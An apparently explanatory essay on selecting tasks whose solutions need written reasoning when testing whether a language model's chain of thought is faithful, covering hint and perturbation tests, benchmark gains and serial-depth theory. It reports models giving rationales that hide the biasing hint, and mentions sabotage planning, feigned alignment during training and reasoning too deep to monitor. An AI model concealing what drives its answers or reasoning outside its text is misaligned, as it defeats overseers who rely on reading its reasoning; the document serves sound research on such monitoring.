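# Choosing tasks that need written reasoning when testing whether a model's chain of thought is faithful

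## What a faithfulness test measures and why the task matters

A chain of thought (CoT) is the step-by-step text that a large language model writes before its final answer. For example, a model asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm will typically note that it needs the third side, use the Pythagorean theorem to get 13 cm, and add the three lengths before answering 30 cm. Writing out the steps tends to improve the answers, especially in mathematics. Much AI safety work also relies on people reading these steps in the hope of catching a mistake or a harmful plan in time.

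That only works if the text has something to do with how the model reached its answer. Faithfulness is the degree to which the written reasoning reflects the process that produced the answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues set three conditions for full faithfulness: the steps must be sound, the answer must depend on them, and they must disclose everything that influenced it. Their example of unfaithful reasoning uses the triangle again, this time with a false line added to the prompt, "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm". A model may copy the 32 into its last step without indicating where it came from.

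One common worry is post-hoc reasoning, which the model writes after it has already settled on an answer. Although the CoT appears before the answer, the model may have had the answer as soon as it processed the question, in which case the steps only justify it. Such a justification can still be accurate, but nothing ensures that it is.

Researchers can't check whether a chain of thought (CoT) is faithful by comparing it with the model's internal reasoning, because nobody yet fully knows how a model arrives at a conclusion. The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* raises this problem with much of the literature and argues that the experiments test an easier question, which is whether the final answer varies with anything besides the CoT.

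### Perturbation tests and hint tests

A perturbation test alters a model's written reasoning, by cutting it short, adding an error or rewording it, and checks whether the answer changes. In an example from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, by Lanham, Chen and colleagues, a model asked what 5! equals writes that 1×2×3×4×5 = 120. The experimenter changes the 120 to 100 and asks for the final answer. If the model now answers 100, it is using the written line, but if it still answers 120, it got the number from somewhere else.

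A hint test changes the prompt and leaves the reasoning alone. The experimenter asks a question with and without a hint at some answer, keeps the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer, and checks whether the CoT states that the hint played a part. In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) used the hint "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is X", with X picked at random. Under their fairly strict standard, a CoT that mentions the professor but doesn't give the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer still counts as unfaithful.

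Hint tests go back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin and colleagues, 2023). In one version, the prompt opened with worked multiple-choice examples whose answer was always "(A)". Models then wrote reasoning that justified "(A)" on a new question too, according to *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024), which Turpin co-wrote. In another version, the user suggested an answer. Barez and colleagues report that the accuracy of the models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, fell by as much as 36%, and that the models' explanations never mentioned the pattern. If a model picks "(A)" only when the pattern is there, and its written reasoning never refers to the pattern, then the answer can't rest wholly on that reasoning.

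The size of the effect depends a lot on the set-up. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) reports a drop of only 1.2 points from the same always-(A) trick on different tasks. The models' failure to mention the clue seems more consistent. Chua and colleagues tested nine kinds of bias on GPT-3.5 and on versions of it that they had trained further, and checked by hand 1,040 answers that followed a bias. For most of the nine, none of the CoTs mentioned the bias. The biased reasoning can still look plausible. On a question about oil spills, GPT-3.5 reasoned that spills reduce the supply of nutrients, which supported option A. When the prompt was biased towards B, it reasoned that oil breaks down and adds nutrients, which supported B. Chen and colleagues applied the method to newer reasoning models in 2025.

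### When the model could have answered anyway

If the model can get the question right with a direct answer, one with no written reasoning before it, the results of both kinds of test are hard to interpret, whatever the outcome.

In a perturbation test, the experimenter damages the model's written reasoning and checks whether the answer changes. If the model can answer the question without that reasoning, its answer should stay the same. *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* gives a thought experiment in which a machine takes over a person's voice and makes them say that everyone in France speaks Italian. The machine then releases them just before the last word of a sentence about the language most commonly spoken in Paris. The person can say "Italian", which is false but consistent with the forced statement, or "French", which is true but contradicts it. "French" seems the better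 choice, but the perturbation test would count it as unfaithful.

Results on easy tasks are largely consistent with this argument. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) removed one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 models. When the task was to label a review as positive or negative, removing a sentence changed GPT-5.4's label 0.1% of the time and DeepSeek-V3.2's 11% of the time. Writing out the steps had not improved DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy. Basu and Chakraborty call such reasoning decorative. The term is fair, but a review that reads "very, very slow" hardly needs a five-step analysis, so it would be surprising if the label depended on any one step.

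The same goes for clues. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, argues that there is no strong reason to expect a clue to appear in the CoT if the model can take it in within one forward pass, the single run through the network that yields one token of text. A model needs no written reasoning to use a note that gives the answer as (A).

So a failed test is roughly what one should expect on an easy item. The failure can't show how the model behaves when it depends on written reasoning, which is often the case that matters for safety. METR gives the examples of planning sabotage and pretending to share the developers' aims during training, which are complicated enough that a model would probably benefit from reasoning through them in writing.

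A rationale that leaves out the real cause of an answer misleads readers who trust it, even when the question is easy. Barez and colleagues are concerned with such readers, including doctors and lawyers. A failed hint test does establish this kind of omission, so it is evidence about how well the CoT explains an answer to a reader. It is much weaker evidence about whether difficult reasoning would show up in the CoT.

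Passing on easy items doesn't prove much either. A model that answers "Italian" in the Paris case passes the perturbation test, but this only shows that it followed a text someone else had corrupted. With its original text, it might have answered "French" without using the steps. Hint tests have a similar problem. Lewis-Lim and colleagues tracked the probability that a model gave to its final answer after each step of reasoning. When the reasoning model QwQ-32B answered hard science questions and its CoT openly credited the clue, the probability of the clued answer was high before the first step and stayed about level, so the text had little or no influence on the answer. In some smaller models, they found that the text steered the model towards the clued answer without ever acknowledging the clue.

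A CoT can lead sensibly to the model's answer without being faithful. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) show why in *Faithfulness as Information Flow* by separating three properties. A CoT is sufficient if the answer can be recovered from the text alone. It is complete if the prompt adds nothing further about the answer once the text is known. The answer causally depends on the CoT if changing the text changes the answer. A CoT can be fully sufficient even when the model takes its answer straight from the prompt. On a question that is easy for the model, the text and the answer will nearly always agree, since both are right.

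### Necessary for which model?

A useful test therefore needs items with necessary reasoning, meaning that the model being tested cannot reliably solve them without written reasoning. People tend to forget that this depends on the model as well as the item.

Models can solve some GSM8K problems without written reasoning, even though these grade-school word problems take two to eight steps each. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) tested two models from one family on 800 of the problems, with and without written reasoning. With it, they scored about the same, 91.1% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 93.8% for the 32-billion-parameter model. Limited to direct answers, they scored 23.1% and 39.9%, so the larger model directly solved at least a sixth of the problems that the smaller one could not. Both models date from 2024, and today's strongest models presumably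 solve a larger share of GSM8K directly.

How often a model changes its answer after the CoT depends on its training as well as its size. Lewis-Lim and colleagues gave different types of models the same commonsense, law-exam and science questions. Models trained on the written reasoning of a stronger model changed their initial answer in 65% of cases, compared with 25% for ordinary instruction-tuned models and 24% for models that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning.

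Saying that a model cannot do a task without written reasoning is also a weaker claim than saying that no model of its design could. The stronger claim rests on the architecture. A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, has a fixed number of layers, and a result from a late layer can get back to an early one only through a token that the model has written. This limits how many dependent operations the model can perform in sequence without writing a token. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) calculates upper bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models, counting elementary operations such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The bound is 4,490 operations for the smallest model and 11,662 for the largest.

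Those are upper bounds. A computation that needs a longer sequence has to pass through the text, but one that needs a shorter sequence may or may not, depending on what the model learned in training. Other theory is even further from practice. Kurtulush calculated that one formal impossibility result for transformers starts to apply to the 7-billion-parameter model only when the prompt's length in tokens is a number with more than 10^34 digits. Benchmark prompts run to a few hundred or a few thousand tokens. So the architecture helps explain why writing steps down is useful, but we have to test a particular model to find out which word problems it can solve without written steps.

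A perturbation test can't replace comparing a model's accuracy with and without written reasoning. On GSM8K, Basu and Chakraborty found that the model Kimi-K2.5 scored 96% with written reasoning and 2% without, yet removing any single sentence changed its answer only about 1% of the time. Perhaps the model needed the text as a whole but could lose any one sentence because the neighbouring sentences repeated its content. The 2% may not be reliable, though. The same model scored 3% on direct answers to the positive-or-negative task, where guessing would get about half, so something other than weak reasoning was probably spoiling its direct answers. They tried stricter output formats, got 0%, and took this to rule out a formatting problem, but a score that far below chance suggests there was one.

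### The same cut on two questions

Suppose an experimenter gives a model two questions, cuts its CoT off after the first step each time and demands an answer.

The first question is "What is the capital of Australia?" The model writes that Sydney is the largest city, that parliament sits in Canberra, and that the capital is therefore Canberra. The experimenter cuts everything after the sentence about Sydney. The second question is a calculation: start with 17, multiply by 6, subtract 35, multiply by 4, add 58, halve the result and multiply by 7. The model writes 102, 67, 268, 326, 163 and finally 1,141. The experimenter cuts everything after 102. Suppose also that in earlier tests without any CoT, the model reliably got the capital right and the calculation wrong.

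| | The answer stays the same | The answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Capital of Australia | "Canberra". Expected, since the model could recall it from the start. Says almost nothing about whether its reasoning is faithful in general. | "Sydney". The leftover sentence pulled the model away from an answer it could give directly. Shows that text can sway it, not that it needed the text. |
| Six-step calculation | "1,141". A surprise that needs explaining. | Some other number. The model needed the missing lines to get to 1,141. |

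The surprising result in the bottom row may have an ordinary explanation. The model may be able to do five operations without writing them out, even though it fails at six, or the earlier check may have underestimated its ability. Moving the cut and repeating the check would help test these explanations. If both are wrong, the result is interesting because the model is doing the work somewhere the text doesn't show. The changed answer shows that the model relied on the missing lines, but not whether those lines fully described what it did.

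In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this contrast on real benchmarks. They stopped two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS, at various points in their reasoning and forced them to answer. They also trained probes, small classifiers that predict the final answer from the model's internal activations, and had another model read the text so far and judge whether it had reached an answer. On MMLU-Redux, exam questions that mostly call for recall, the forced answers and the probes matched the eventual answer with high accuracy from the beginning, well before the model reading the text could detect an answer. On GPQA-Diamond, graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved at similar rates.

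The difference between recall and science questions was clearer for DeepSeek-R1 than for GPT-OSS. The gap between the rates at which the probe and the reader of the text gained accuracy was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 0.435 and 0.227 for GPT-OSS. So even the harder science questions did not guarantee that GPT-OSS's text kept pace with its answer. Model size also mattered. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, the probe's accuracy on the recall questions started near chance and rose sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. Questions that are close to useless for testing the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 might therefore be a fair test of the small model.

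## Which kinds of problem gain from written reasoning

The only sure way to find questions that a model can't answer directly is to try them on that model, but earlier results can narrow the search. Many researchers have compared models' accuracy with and without a CoT. The difference (the reasoning gain) is generally large in mathematics and tasks that resemble it, and small almost everywhere else.

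The most thorough study of which problems gain from written reasoning is *To CoT or not to CoT?* by Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024). They searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences for experiments that tested the same model on the same dataset with and without a chain of thought (CoT), and found 1,218 comparisons in 110 papers. The average gain from CoT was 14.2 percentage points for symbolic and algorithmic tasks, such as sorting words or finding the shortest path through a graph, 12.3 for mathematics and 6.9 for logic. Across all other categories, including translation, reading comprehension and commonsense questions, models averaged 56.8% with CoT and 56.1% without.

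The paper also reports tests of 14 models on 20 datasets. Averaged over the models, a chain of thought raised accuracy from 22.6% to 50.2% on the mathematical datasets and from 45.2% to 56.1% on the symbolic ones. Accuracy on commonsense questions went from 74.8% to 75.7%, and accuracy on reading comprehension also barely changed. The paper cites gains as large as 66.9 percentage points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH, a set of competition problems, though its full results include gains of up to 67.2 and 45.3.

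These are some of the results for GPT-4o, in percent:

| Dataset | Content | Direct answer | With CoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems | 58.8 | 95.8 |
| GSM8K-Hard | The same problems with larger numbers | 26.0 | 60.3 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 35.2 | 73.3 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Mixed puzzles, many of them algorithmic | 64.5 | 84.6 |
| MuSR murder mysteries | Long stories with clues | 70.8 | 87.6 |
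| MuSiQue | Questions that chain several facts | 70.1 | 73.5 |
| ARC-Easy | School science | 98.1 | 98.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 87.3 | 86.5 |
| StrategyQA | Yes-or-no questions with unstated steps | 85.5 | 84.5 |

Sprague and colleagues' result on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that they classify under mathematics, looks wrong. Every model scored between 18% and 29% with or without a CoT, which is about what guessing among four options gives. With a CoT, the top scorer was Llama 2 7B, one of the weakest models on nearly everything else. A fault in the set-up seems more likely than a real finding about science questions, especially as Boppana and colleagues later saw DeepSeek-R1 score well above chance on a subset of GPQA as it reasoned. In any case, a dataset on which the model fails both with and without a CoT is no use for testing faithfulness, because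 the model's reasoning isn't getting it to the answer.

### Symbolic tasks and the equals sign

Sprague and colleagues call a task symbolic if it maps naturally onto a formal system that people agree on, such as arithmetic or first-order logic. Computing 12 × 4 is a symbolic task. Their example of a non-symbolic question is where on a river one could hold a cup upright and catch water on a sunny day. Someone could write out the physics, but there is no standard way to do it.

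How symbolic a task is can be a matter of degree. A MuSR murder mystery relies on a formal rule that the murderer is whoever had the means, the motive and the opportunity, but working out from a story who had a motive takes a lot of common sense. Some tasks are also more symbolic than they look. One part of BIG-Bench Hard seems to test spatial reasoning but can be solved by counting steps. The moral scenarios in MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions, ask for two judgements, so the model has to combine two answers.

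Written reasoning produced a modest gain on MMLU as a whole. *To CoT or not to CoT?* attributes as much as 95% of that gain to questions where an equals sign appeared in either the question or the model's response. That figure is close to the top of the range across models. The share was 94% for Llama 3.1 70B, whose total gain was only 1.9 points, 57.6% for GPT-4o, and just 9.8% for Llama 2 7B. The pattern is stronger on MMLU Pro, a harder version with far more calculation, where GPT-4o's share was 96.7%.

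Even GPT-4o's 57.6% is a large share of the gain, since only about a tenth of the MMLU questions were in the equals-sign group. That works out to a gain of roughly 23 points on those questions and 2 points on the rest.

A mixed benchmark needs to be split by problem type before it is used to test faithfulness. A perturbation test on all of MMLU would mostly test GPT-4o on questions it can answer without written reasoning. The model could then look unfaithful overall even if it relied on every written step in the calculation problems.

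Subject labels are not a reliable way to identify questions that gain from written reasoning. Business was among the MMLU Pro subjects where Llama 3.1 gained most, because many of its questions are calculations about money. Checking for an equals sign in the question or the model's output works better, but because this partly depends on what the model writes, a tester has to collect the CoTs before sorting the questions.

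### Planning and execution

To solve a word problem, a model has to decide which calculations to do (planning) and then do them (execution). Sprague and colleagues separated planning from execution by having models write a plan as a Python program. Then either the model gave the answer straight away, the model worked through the program step by step, or a Python interpreter ran the program.

GPT-4o Mini scored 32.8% on GSM8K when it answered directly, and only 39.3% when it wrote a plan and then answered directly. When it wrote a plan and worked through it, it scored 92.0%, close to its 94.2% with ordinary CoT. When an interpreter ran the programs instead, the score was 90.5%, so most of the programs must have been right. On GSM8K-Hard, the interpreter's score was 70.4% and CoT's was 52.2%, presumably because the model makes mistakes with large numbers.

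A plan is a form of written reasoning, but it was nearly useless here without the intermediate results. This suggests that the results of the calculation are a more promising target for a perturbation test than the sentences describing what the model will do next. It also suggests quickly checking whether solving a candidate task produces intermediate results that the model would need to keep track of.

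The evidence from logic is less clear. On the easier deductive problems in the ContextHub dataset, Llama 3.1 8B scored 23.0% with direct answers, 55.8% with just a plan and 73.0% with an ordinary CoT, so planning seems to account for more than half of the gain. But 23.0% is worse than guessing among the three possible answers (true, false or neither), so the plan may have helped partly by getting the model to use the labels properly. On FOLIO, another logic dataset, Llama 3.1 70B scored 69.5% directly and 72.4% with a CoT, so there is a gain of only 2.9 points to explain.

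### Several steps are not enough

Sprague and colleagues compared models' scores with and without written reasoning on datasets not classed as mathematics or logic. They found a statistically significant gain from written reasoning in 59 of 182 comparisons. Nearly half of those gains were on MMLU and MMLU Pro, and came mostly from mathematics questions. The main gains not explained by mathematics were on StrategyQA and MuSR.

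StrategyQA contains questions such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, which a person would answer by working out when Aristotle lived and when laptops appeared. Its designers wanted questions that are easier to answer in steps, and 10 of the 14 models gained significantly from written reasoning. GPT-4o did not, probably because it can make such a simple inference without writing it down.

On MuSR, the gain from a CoT varies by type of story. GPT-4o gained 16.8 points on the murder mysteries and 22.3 on stories about where people think an object is, but almost nothing on problems about assigning people to tasks. The gain on the assignment problems depended on the prompt. Without an example to follow, Llama 3.1 70B scored 65.2% with a CoT and 66.8% directly. With one worked example in the prompt, it scored 89.2% with a CoT and 63.6% directly. Anyone who tried only the first prompt would have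 rejected a dataset that is well suited to testing faithfulness.

By contrast, a CoT did not help on average on MuSiQue, even though its questions chain several facts together, much like asking for the capital of the country whose scientist discovered penicillin. Accuracy averaged over the 14 models was 62.4% with a CoT and 63.5% without. Sprague and colleagues suggest that models gain little from a CoT on datasets like StrategyQA because the steps are easy to carry out. The same may be true of MuSiQue, where each step is a lookup. The number of steps a person would take is therefore a poor guide to whether a model needs to write them down, and so to whether a task suits a faithfulness test.

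### Newer models

All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and they wrote a CoT because they were prompted to. Leading models are now trained to reason at length. Most later studies compare a model's thinking mode with its ordinary mode, or reasoning models with ordinary ones.

In *When Does Reasoning Matter?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) trained models of five sizes on answers that a larger model had written with its reasoning mode on or off. On mathematics and open-ended tasks, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on answers with reasoning matched or came close to a 14-billion-parameter model trained on answers without it. The benefit was smaller and less consistent on general multiple-choice questions. *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) includes 72 domains where thinking helps little or not at all. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) summarises that benchmark and lists algorithms,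 arithmetic, geometry, formal logic and strategic games among the tasks that do benefit.

If switching on a model's thinking mode makes no difference, that doesn't prove the model could have answered directly, because with the mode off it can still write a few steps in its reply unless the prompt forbids it. The length of the reasoning isn't a reliable sign that a task needs it either. Models in *OptimalThinkingBench* wrote more for science and engineering questions than for history, but the amount of extra thinking they did in a domain did not correlate significantly with the accuracy they gained.

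Some non-symbolic tasks now show clear gains. *The Metacognitive Bottleneck* (2025) reports 19.25% accuracy on Japanese riddles for reasoning models and 9.42% for others. *PerSo* (2026) tested Qwen-3.5 on conversations in which one person tries to persuade another. With thinking on, the largest version gained 7.75 points on one type of question but lost 1.5 on questions about what people believed. The paper's explanation is that thinking helps when the text is ambiguous and not when it states the relevant information openly. On the commonsense questions in *BrainBench* (2026), extended thinking helped with social intent but hurt on some trick questions where the first guess was right.

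The riddle result compares different models, so something besides reasoning could explain part of it. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) shows how such a comparison can mislead. Reasoning models scored about 2 points below chat models at giving emotional support, and an earlier version attributed the gap to reasoning. The researchers then switched thinking on and off within the same models in 11 comparisons, found no effect, and withdrew the claim.

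It is still disputed whether written reasoning helps with theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe or want. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) compared reasoning and non-reasoning models from the same families on three benchmarks. In every pairing, the reasoning model did better on ToMBench and worse on ToMATO. Results were mixed on HiToM, which has stories with up to four layers of beliefs about beliefs. DeepSeek-R1's errors on HiToM clustered in responses of 8,000 to 10,000 characters, and the researchers conclude that long reasoning tends to go wrong.

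A simpler explanation may be that the model ran out of tokens before answering, since the researchers generally capped output at 2,048. They also found that stopping Qwen3-8B's thinking at 1,500 tokens and making it answer raised its HiToM score from 48.1% to 70.6%, which fits this explanation as well as theirs. Two other 2026 studies favour reasoning. In *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, models with thinking on were much better at judging when it was worth paying to lie to an opponent. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* also reports an advantage, based partly on comparing Claude with thinking on and off.

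### When reasoning lowers accuracy

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, looked for tasks on which a CoT does harm, starting with ones where thinking in words makes people do worse. In one task, the model saw 15 strings of letters that followed a hidden grammar and had to say whether a new string followed it too. GPT-4o got 87.5% right when it answered directly and 64.4% with a CoT, where guessing would get 50%. Accuracy fell less for most of the other models, and did not fall for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A CoT also made all six vision models tested worse at matching faces. Results on three other tasks were mixed, and reasoning generally helped models notice logical contradictions.

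For the grammar task, whether the model has a calculation to carry out is a better guide to choosing datasets than the label "symbolic". The task is symbolic in the sense that a short program generates the strings from formal rules. But the model doesn't know those rules and has to pick up a pattern from examples, so it has nothing to calculate.

Other symbolic tasks are too easy to gain from written reasoning. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tested models on manipulating individual characters. Thinking made Qwen3.6-27B worse at recognising palindromes and made essentially no difference to Gemma4-31B on four tasks it had nearly mastered. Written reasoning doesn't always help on logic datasets either. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), thinking models won on four of six benchmarks but lost to ordinary ones on LogiQA2, a set of logic questions that, according to the paper, mostly rewards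 pattern recognition.

Simple labelling is a poor choice for the same reason. *Task Complexity Matters* (2026) found that models with reasoning scored 4.8 points lower on average when labelling film reviews as positive or negative. Basu and Chakraborty likewise found that removing a sentence of reasoning rarely changes such a label. Thinking was more useful for assigning fine-grained emotion labels, where *Task Complexity Matters* found that it helped in 12 of 14 comparisons. With images, *Look Light, Think Heavy* (2026) found that a CoT had marginal or even negative effects on mainly perceptual tasks.

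When a chain of thought lowers accuracy on a task, a perturbation test might still show that the model relies on its reasoning, but that reasoning would be misleading the model, like the leftover sentence about Sydney.

### Choosing datasets

Multi-step arithmetic, competition mathematics and algorithmic tasks are the best tasks to start with. MuSR's murder mysteries and object stories are worth trying for reasoning in ordinary language. Commonsense questions, factual recall, reading comprehension and simple sentiment labelling are best avoided, as is MuSiQue, despite its many steps. MMLU, MMLU Pro and BIG-Bench Hard are usable only when filtered to questions that involve real calculation or tracking.

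Even in the best category, a model may solve many problems without written reasoning. GSM8K is in that category, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still solved 62.2% of it with direct answers in 2024. The size of the gain from a CoT can also mislead, because testers usually care about the problems that the model gets right with a CoT, and similar gains can be different shares of those problems. GPT-4o gained 37.0 points on GSM8K and 34.3 on GSM8K-Hard. If it also gets right with a CoT everything that it can solve directly, then about 61% of the problems it got right with a CoT on GSM8K didn't need one. GSM8K-Hard is better, but the share is still 43%.

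Difficulty also matters within a single type of problem. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) gave pairs of thinking and non-thinking models the same puzzles at increasing levels of complexity. The non-thinking models did as well or better on the simplest puzzles, the thinking models did better at medium complexity, and both kinds scored zero on the hardest. Only the middle range is useful for testing faithfulness, and it shifts as models improve, so puzzles that were too hard for the models of 2025 may be suitable for current ones.

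Written reasoning can also help one model and hurt another on the same task. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), thinking improved Qwen3's predictions by about 5 points, while telling Llama 3.1 to reason first lowered its accuracy from 30.02% to 27.38%. On a second test set, reasoning raised Llama 3.1's accuracy from 12.80% to 36.29%. Such unstable results may reflect whether the model gives a usable answer as much as how well it reasons.

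Reasoning can matter on individual questions even when the average gain is near zero, because gains on some questions can cancel losses on others. On the hardest HiToM stories, Gong and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B answered 58 questions correctly whether thinking was on or off, another 49 only with it on, and 39 only with it off. The net gain is 10 questions, but the reasoning may have been necessary on up to 49. Some of those will be luck, so a tester would need to run each question several times, with a proper no-reasoning baseline, to decide which to keep.

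## Building problems whose steps must be done in order

Existing datasets mix problems that a model can answer without written reasoning with problems that it can't, so a tester has to sort them. A tester can instead generate problems in which each step depends on the previous result, and add steps until the model can no longer answer directly. There is good reason to expect this to happen eventually because of how transformers are designed, but there is no simple way to predict how many steps it will take.

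### Why a direct answer has limited room

A transformer's fixed number of layers limits how many steps it can do in order in one forward pass. In a three-layer model, a result from the first layer can feed into the second and then the third, but then the model has to output something. A longer prompt gives every layer more to work on in parallel, but it doesn't add layers. If the model writes down an intermediate result, it can use all its layers again for the next steps.

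A model can do more than one step per layer without writing anything. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, trained small transformers on lists of rearrangements of five objects. The models had to find which single rearrangement, out of 60 possible answers, has the same effect as the whole list. Without writing anything, two-layer models could track about 8 rearrangements, four-layer models about 30 and eight-layer models about 110, so doubling the number of layers nearly quadrupled the number of steps. Models that wrote the running result after every rearrangement solved lists of all lengths up to 128.

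He and colleagues also trained four-layer models to write the running result less often, for instance after every second rearrangement. These models never did better than guessing. The paper presents this as evidence that the number of written steps must grow with the length of the list, but that number would still grow if the models wrote half as many steps. A model of this size can evidently combine two rearrangements in one pass, so the result looks more like a failure of training.

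### What the theorems prove

Computer scientists have made the fixed-depth argument precise by comparing transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple operations. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from an input to an output. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how a transformer's power depends on the number of tokens it can write before answering, for an input of length n:

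| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | At most the problems in the class TC0, which constant-depth circuits of moderate size can solve if their gates can count |
| About log n | At most the problems that a computer can solve with a logarithmic amount of memory. Merrill and Sabharwal knew of no concrete problem where so few tokens help |
| About n | Among other things, any problem of updating one of a fixed number of states after each input symbol |
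| A polynomial in n, such as n² or n³ | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

These results assume that the model has a fixed number of layers and that the precision of its internal numbers grows only logarithmically with the length of the text. The results about what a transformer can do also assume that attention averages evenly over the positions it selects and ignores the current position, and that the model uses a slightly generalised form of layer normalisation, the operation that rescales a layer's inputs.

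Claims about what a transformer can't do mostly depend on unproved conjectures. For state tracking, the conjecture is that TC0 is smaller than NC1, the class of problems solvable by circuits whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length. He et al. still listed it as open in September 2026.

In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li and colleagues (2024) studied a more restricted transformer that stores every number with a fixed number of bits. As He and colleagues restate the theorem, one forward pass of such a model can compute only what constant-depth circuits without counting gates can. Such circuits provably can't tell whether a long string of bits has an odd number of ones, so this limit doesn't depend on an unproven conjecture. According to the summary in *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026), a chain of thought lets a model with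 a fixed number of layers solve serial problems that would otherwise take proportionally more layers.

The theorems don't establish whether a model can solve a particular ten-step problem. As Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) point out in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, the theorems concern inputs that grow without limit, whereas real models have a large but fixed context window. At any one length there are finitely many inputs, so a big enough circuit could store all the answers. The theorems guarantee failure only beyond some length, and they don't specify that length.

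Most of these results also concern only the worst case, so a model that is bound to fail on some inputs could still answer nearly all of a tester's problems. But for rearrangements of five objects, He and colleagues show that direct answers do essentially no better than guessing on long enough random lists, assuming a slightly stronger version of the conjecture.

Models also fail at problems that the theorems don't rule out. He and colleagues gave Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters the rearrangement problem in words, as a series of rotations of an object with 60 possible orientations. The prompt listed where each rotation leads from each orientation. Without its chain of thought, no model got more than 3.0% right even with four rotations, compared with 1.7% for guessing. The toy four-layer models had managed about 30 steps.

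Qwen3's direct answers were just as poor on a version where the order of the rotations doesn't matter. In theory, a transformer can answer that version directly at any length, and the small models trained on it did. Qwen3 presumably never learned the method, or couldn't recognise the problem when it was presented as a table of named orientations. So a tester can use a theorem to decide which kinds of problem to build, but still has to try them on the model.

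### Opaque serial depth

Opaque serial depth, the measure behind Brown-Cohen and colleagues' bounds for Gemma 3, is an attempt to give a number for a particular model, which the theorems don't do. The definition treats the model's whole computation as one circuit in which some points, normally the tokens, are interpretable. The opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path between interpretable points in the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same thing. The limit on size rules out circuits that just store every answer.

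Finding the shallowest circuit is generally intractable, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate an upper bound on its depth from the network's operations. Each operation takes at most two numbers. Multiplying by a weight counts as 1, and adding four numbers counts as 2 because they can be added in pairs. A toy network with one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output comes to 9, with 2 for the first hidden layer, 4 for the second and 3 for the output. For the largest Gemma 3 model, the bound is 11,322 + 20 × log₂ T, where T is the length of the text in tokens, so doubling the text adds 20.

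The result depends heavily on what counts as interpretable. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) examines a model that refines many tokens at once over several rounds. The model's bound is 1.1 times that of the corresponding ordinary Gemma model if the intermediate drafts count as interpretable, and 28.6 times if they don't.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose firmer rules. Roughly, a point counts as interpretable if it outputs text in tokens whose meaning the model first learned from ordinary pre-training. Their organisation, Redwood Research, gives a rule of thumb for standard transformers:

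depth ≈ layers × (4 × log₂ of the hidden dimension + log₂ of the text length + 17)

Both logarithms are rounded up. The hidden dimension is how many numbers the model uses to represent each token. A model with 64 layers and a hidden dimension of 4,096, processing a text of 131,072 tokens, would have a depth of 64 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 5,248. Redwood allows more powerful elementary operations than Brown-Cohen and colleagues do, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable.

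Figures like these are far too loose for choosing test items. Multiplying a small number by 5, adding 2 and taking a remainder needs only a few operations, so a bound of several thousand operations doesn't rule out a problem with hundreds of such rounds. But the Qwen3 models failed at four rotations.

The measure is more useful for noticing when a new architecture might require longer problems. If a model passes internal vectors from one step to the next instead of words, its opaque depth grows with every such step, and problems that were long enough for older models may be too short. According to Redwood Research, no open-source model that reasons in words has a depth above 17,000. Outsiders don't know the figures for closed models. Redwood thinks greater depth may be part of why OpenAI's Astra has a chain of thought that is much harder to monitor than those of earlier models, though it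 says the cause is unclear.

### Problems with an adjustable number of steps

The simplest construction is a rule that the model must apply repeatedly. For example, the model starts from 3, multiplies by 5, adds 2, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 11, then repeats these three operations on the result until it has done them n times. A short program can generate the problems and their answers, and the tester sets n.

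Rearrangements offer fewer shortcuts. Starting from ABCDE, swapping positions 1 and 2 and then positions 2 and 3 gives BCADE, but the same swaps in the opposite order give CABDE. The model therefore can't get the answer just by counting how often each swap occurs. The theory predicts trouble only with five or more objects, because constant-depth circuits can combine a list of swaps of any length when there are four or fewer.

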